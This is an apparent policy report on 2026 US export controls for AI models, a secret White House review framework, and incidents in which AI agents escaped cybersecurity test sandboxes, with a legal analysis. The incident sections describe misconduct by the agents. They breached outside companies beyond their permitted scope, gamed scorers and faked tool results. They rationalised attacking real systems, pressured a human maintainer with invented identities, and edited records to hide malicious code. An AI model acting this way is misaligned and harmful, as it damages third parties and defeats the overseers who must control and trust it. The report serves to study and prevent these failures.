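Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

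The letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Commerce Department's regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign spies. But the law firm could find no precedent for turning a rule about particular countries into a worldwide licence requirement.

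A more basic legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. When a user in Toronto types a question, a computer run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners processes it and sends back text, but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that this kind of remote software use was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

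The government could respond by citing the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. Commerce could also argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because the rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

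Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably isn't a controlled release just because someone could use that access to distill the model.

Rozenshtein suggests a different basis for export controls. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A control on that basis would cover particular answers from the model, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. Under this theory, a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

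Commerce's legal position seems strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology, and weakest for ordinary customers, who felt most of the effect. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Five days earlier, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had objected in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act, what grounds it would accept for lifting the controls, and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard.

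Hoefer thinks that last question matters most. Commerce never said which of two tests it was applying. The first would restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't already get elsewhere. Under that test, Fable 5 should have stayed available if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The second would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. There is a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and it may have spread by the time officials prove it is new. The second test is also easier to administer, since officials would not need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that could justify a restriction, so the government would need to explain why it chose one company's model.

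The choice may also have been political. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. These events give some reason to suspect retaliation, but Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and two weeks later they asked Anthropic's main rival to restrict its new model.

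### How the controls ended

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption letter, which credits Anthropic with "significant progress" and lets Lutnick change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the first organisations to regain access got the version with fewer safeguards, presumably because the government trusted them and could name them.

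On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for releases. The government had not ordered this, but the result was much like Anthropic's partial restoration.

On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as Anthropic had intended, and the company was still negotiating with the government over which of its Glasswing partners could use it.

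Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the government needed to withdraw the model. However, Anthropic is the source for CAISI's view, and even very strong safeguards can have one serious weakness.

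The letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing for government research, quickly report significant bypasses, and join the new clearinghouse.

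Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Paubox, an email security company, reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

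Anthropic drafted a scale for rating bypasses, hoping to make future decisions less arbitrary. Its criteria are how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily someone could learn the technique. If eight other models could do the same thing, the Amazon finding would score low for added ability, but a government that preferred to restrict any dangerous ability might disregard that score.

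### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete but did not describe it. The next day representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed it at the White House. They could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies were relying largely on memory for its contents.

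Public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model, meaning one kept on the developer's or its partners' computers, that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. A month later, one person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making such a model. The classified benchmark may be more precise, but companies that cannot see it cannot use it to tell whether their models are covered.

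During the review, the framework would limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. These precautions seem meant to protect the model from thieves and spies. Nothing in the reports suggests that the framework deals with what the model might do to other people's computers.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. This helps reviewers judge what customers will be able to do, since a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in development. But it leaves out the period when a developer trains and tests a model on its own network. A review of models close to release would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed before the companies met.

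The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, might not have to take part.

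There are practical reasons for exempting open models. No agency can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it, and small developers might struggle with a government review. Companies such as Nvidia also argue that open models help defenders. But the inability to recall copies is also a reason to test an open model before its release, since a later test would come too late to change anything. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, while the developer of a closed model can quickly add a new classifier, as Anthropic did.

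The exemption also leaves other policies to address Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Hoefer's view that a voluntary cooperation scheme was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, both advanced open models. Officials had considered other measures, including trade restrictions and an advisory against using Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the exemption might help Chinese developers of open models.

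Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents involving unreleased models. The framework also named no single office to run the reviews, so companies did not know whom to contact or who would have access to their models. The White House still had not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

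Secrecy could also reduce participation, because companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about, Semafor reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to withhold the framework was "baffling". The order had required classifying only the benchmark, and the administration gave no public reason for withholding the rest.

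### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", and the order states that it creates no licence requirement.

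The administration's position matches the published rules, none of which requires a developer to submit a model. No public evidence shows that officials have punished a company for declining a review. Commerce acted against Fable 5 because of a reported bypass after its release, and the person close to Anthropic said the company had cooperated with testing beforehand. Most developers could still release models without asking anyone, especially if the models were open or less advanced.

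The leading companies had less freedom to skip the review. They had just seen Commerce force a rival's product off the market within hours, under threat of criminal penalties and without publishing a standard. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework. Officials had approved users one by one during the limited release of GPT-5.6, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House considered its model a security risk. Even Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in *Anthropic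 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World, 2026).

The scheme was voluntary on paper, but less so in practice for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was not quite a licensing system either, because a company with a licence normally knows what it had to prove and can rely on the result. The leading developers faced much of the burden of licensing without that security. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable 5 on 9 June and lost the use of it three days later.

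The critics want different things. Thierer objects to the burden itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents (Fortune, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models and to work with Congress on a public law. Anthropic, whose models the government had withdrawn, wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

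## The containment failures disclosed from July to September 2026

On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, agents in an OpenAI hacking test took administrator control of a server inside the company's research network. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google disclosed that agents had acted against outside organisations during tests. In several cases, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. But OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to reach Hugging Face, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

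### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the internal server that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the server, so others found such notes and added their own, even though the agents were supposed to work separately.

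By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. The table below lists events from then until OpenAI's public disclosure and is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
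| 27 June | An alert reports agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the scanning to a hacking test and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The server has crashed, and responders find that agents have administrator control of it | Responders know of the takeover, but the leaders in charge of incident response do not grasp what the agents' messages mean |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests on a rebuilt server | Staff have blocked the routes they know about |
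| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out; OpenAI is unaware of it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | The public knows of the attack but not whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
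| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it starts stopping the tests | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies learn of the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they used leaked passwords to enter accounts on four other online services.

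OpenAI had its best chance to prevent this on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 and 6 July, the company took the server offline, removed the shared login from new work and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. But these repairs closed only particular routes, and the agents found another about a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is right, staff would still have had to act on the alert.

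In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own network, and by then Hugging Face had found and expelled the agents. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when they recognised it. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn where the credentials came from.

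### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

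OpenAI at first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers, without breaking into Hugging Face.

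Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it was using. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that Hugging Face's systems were outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. At least one refused, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting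 a human, and none that tried.

Agents faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples were small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people but could not rule out subtler fakes.

The attack also shrank before anyone deliberately stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment. The investigators suspect an unexpected technical cause. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

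This investigation provides the best outside evidence on the breach, but almost all of its data came from 7 July or later. By agreement, the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's account of the warnings of May and June and of the decision to resume testing.

The researchers could not run the unreleased model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, though OpenAI first gave them only about 285. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

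METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. All three involved test environments at the security company Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

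The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
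- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then rationalised treating the internet as simulated, partly on the grounds that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic considers this worse than an honest mistake, because setting up an account took the model so much effort that a human tester would probably have realised the registry was real.

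Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed an intrusion, so the incidents might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's public disclosure.

The search had missed a case from January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system that month. Anthropic came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to review its incidents. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September. By then it had widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases, according to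 Infosecurity Magazine.

### Cases that reporters and researchers brought to light

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after the news site The Information had learned of it. Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta had released the model in July (SiliconANGLE, *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026). Meta attributed the breach to a configuration error by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Meta did not name the breached company, and senators still called it "undisclosed" in a letter of 7 August (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

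Google was slower to disclose its incident. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). Google had known about the break-ins since July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the newspaper asked. The company said disclosure had been unnecessary because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real.

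An OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during an exercise at Irregular, because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Four competing developers therefore had incidents involving the same testing company. It is unclear whether one configuration error caused them all.

In September, outside researchers added two OpenAI cases to Willison's list. Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. They and Cormac Slade Byrd had already found that agents on web research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Neither case necessarily contradicts OpenAI's statement in late July that its review had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, but the public learned of both from outsiders.

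### The British institute's test

AISI ran the test between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. Seven models attempted hacking exercises in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that it had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one unauthorised action, though most of the actions came from one long sequence by one agent.

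In that sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to vouch for the code and pressed the project's human maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Agents in separate runs cooperated here too, by leaving public instructions for one another and reusing accounts.

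AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, stopped all the runs within an hour and published its account a week later. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

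### The cases compared

| Case | Cause of internet access | Model status | Who detected it | Delay before disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke through the network controls | Mostly an unreleased prototype, plus GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Hugging Face first; OpenAI found the link | 10 days from the start of the intrusion | Stolen credentials, private data and code |
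| Anthropic, first three | Connection open by mistake | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Anthropic, in a later search | Up to about four months; 6 days from discovery | Production data exposed; malicious package run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, fourth | Connection open by mistake | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | About eight months | Settings changed; personal information read |
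| Meta | Connection open by mistake | Muse Spark 1.1, released in July | Unclear | Unclear | Changes to a company's internal systems |
| Google | Test at Irregular; exact cause unclear | Gemini; version unclear | Unclear; Google knew by July | About four months | None, according to Google |
| AISI | Deliberate access | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber filters | AISI, through general security monitoring | One week from detection | None found |

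The longest delays in disclosure occurred mostly because incidents went unnoticed, since Anthropic disclosed its first three cases within a week of finding them. Google, however, knew about its case and chose not to publish it. Detection also depended heavily on people outside the test team. Hugging Face caught the agents in its own systems, and a stranger recognised the malicious code in AISI's case.

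### Security mistakes or model behaviour

Many security specialists saw familiar errors. In *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026), experts concluded that organisations need stronger operational controls. Willison called the AISI result unsurprising because the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own incidents, describing them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

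Good evidence supports this reading. Checking the network before each run would probably have prevented Anthropic's and Meta's cases. The models at Irregular used basic techniques, and Anthropic had falsely told its own models that nothing they could reach was real. OpenAI kept a test running after an alert and restarted testing two days after discovering a takeover. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this benchmark more than a hundredfold.

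Opus 4.7 continued in four runs after recognising that its target was real, while Anthropic's unreleased model and, by Google's account, Gemini stopped. All three had an open connection, so part of the difference must lie in the models or in how they read their tasks. OpenAI's agents also had explicit instructions to use only the intended flaw. AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks cannot be the only cause.

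OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its unreleased model and found that the model tried to probe out-of-bounds infrastructure more often as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned a reward, which made the model more likely to try again. Ordinary training on faulty tasks may therefore have taught it to look for ways around its limits.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's test of this idea. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment supports a link between rewarded cheating and break-ins, but another AI model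 simulated all the tool results. Anthropic does not claim that cheating was the sole cause of its own incidents.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its position and blamed a security failure together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that, in a later analysis, researchers edited a test transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer, and the model acknowledged that possibility but kept attacking. It also reports that each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single model instance that made no attempt at concealment. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had organised themselves, so the term "model behaviour" covers problems of quite different severity.

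Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Google's silence, or with the fact that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

Both explanations seem partly right. Security mistakes mostly explain how the agents reached other people's systems, and the models' behaviour helps explain what they did there. Better isolation is the more dependable remedy for now, because operators can inspect a network connection more easily than a model's tendencies. But it isn't a complete remedy, since OpenAI's agents found new flaws in the isolation and a realistic test like AISI's may need some internet access. A containment rule based only on the Irregular cases would focus on configuration checks, which would not have been enough at OpenAI.

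### What the organisations promised

Besides the network, monitoring and pause rules it announced in August, OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment for agents. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control. It is developing a way to halt all tests of a given type at once and a procedure that specifies who may stop a run when an agent misbehaves. It also plans to discourage such behaviour in training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene.

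Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to common practices:

1. Keep the sandbox offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
3. Confirm that somebody could solve the task by the intended route.
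4. State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

These practices address nearly every failure described above, including the impossible tasks and the false statement that no internet was available, but they are only one company's conditions for access to its models. Anthropic says it also follows them internally and has added a filter that blocks attempted escapes. In the spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it admits that it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outsiders.

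AISI will now require a positive reason for granting internet access and will monitor tests as they run. It will also check that its tasks are solvable and search its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions during non-hacking tests and internal use, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, reported that the forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

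## Whether existing law covered the breaches

California's reporting law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Act probably did, mainly because one of the two models involved was also a commercial product. Anti-hacking laws would clearly have covered a person who did what the agents did, but lawyers disagree about how those laws apply to a company whose software did it without being told to.

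### California's four categories

New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by July 2026, so California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier models that could apply. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

1. Access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The agents took credentials, private data and code from Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt.
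2. Harm from a catastrophic risk. The known harm was nowhere near the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control that causes death or injury. It is debatable whether OpenAI had lost control, since staff could stop the agents once they knew about them, but without an injury the answer makes no difference.
4. Deception of the developer. This category requires no injury, so it is the only one that could cover the breach.

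Arnold and Llerena reached the same conclusion within weeks of the breach, and the statute's wording supports them. The fourth category applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, did so outside certain evaluations, and did so in a way that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena could say little about deception, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had faked tool results to test whether they could fool the automated scorer. The scorer could plausibly count as part of OpenAI's monitoring. But the investigators found little sign that agents were hiding from people. The deception condition is arguably met, though the evidence is thin.

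### Whether the law excludes evaluations

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but the statute's exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be unnecessary if the legislature had meant to exclude every evaluation.

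The narrow exclusion makes sense because researchers sometimes give a model a reason to lie to its overseers to see whether it will. A developer that had to report every lie in such a test would send the state many reports of experiments that worked as planned. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was running, was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, and the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion.

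KQED is therefore probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but wrong about the reason. The same applies to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The reason matters for future breaches because, on their reading, a developer would never have to report anything that happened during a test, even if people died.

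### Whether the breach demonstrated greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so greater ability alone can hardly be enough to meet the condition.

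California's statute requires a material increase in the risk of a disaster on the scale it defines, and a theft of code and credentials is weak evidence of that. Still, the breach involved two things that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. About 700 agents coordinated an attack on a real company for two days without OpenAI's knowledge. Someone who had thought such an event very unlikely in June would have had good reason to raise their estimate of a much worse one.

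The developer makes this judgment first, and alone. It has an obvious interest in finding that its own accident demonstrated nothing new.

### What California officials said on 10 August

The California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

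Snow's conclusion is probably correct, because of the third condition. But he spoke 16 days before the public learned that agents had faked tool results, so he may not have known about the best evidence on the first condition. His view also doesn't bind a court or the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation of the breach.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because incident reports are confidential, neither the public nor most legislators can check. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it, or until about 4 August, to send the state a short private statement.

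SB 53 also requires the emergency office to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and allows it to review their reports, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. This provision received little attention, but Hugging Face could have used it to file a report itself. It helps only when someone outside the AI company notices the breach, and it does not widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

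OpenAI could also have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework, which states that OpenAI sandboxes model execution and restricts outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI could reply that it did restrict traffic and that the agents broke through the restriction, so a violation would be hard to prove from that statement alone. Bonta might have a stronger case based on the company's promises about internal use and incident response, because the on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

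The other incidents of 2026 fit the fourth category even less well. Anthropic's incidents each involved a single model instance that did not try to hide its actions. In the test by Britain's AISI, an agent rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless, but it was deceiving a software project's maintainer and the public, and SB 53 covers only deception of the model's developer.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a laboratory test

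The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty, but several of its provisions could exclude the research prototype that carried out most of the breach. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

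Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes a structural gap in the Act. The duties to test models, secure them and report incidents all begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market, so they may never apply to a prototype that the developer doesn't intend to sell, however dangerous it is.

There are at least three ways around these exemptions. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The agents acted under real-world conditions at Hugging Face, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which suggests a planned test rather than an escape. Anthropic's tests at Irregular raise the same difficulty because the models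 had an open connection from the start that nobody intended.

The second way is to show that internal use already counts as putting the model on the market. The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines count a model as on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might qualify. The argument is weaker for a prototype that OpenAI was only testing for its hacking skills, unless OpenAI also used it for something else. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because they use it only in-house.

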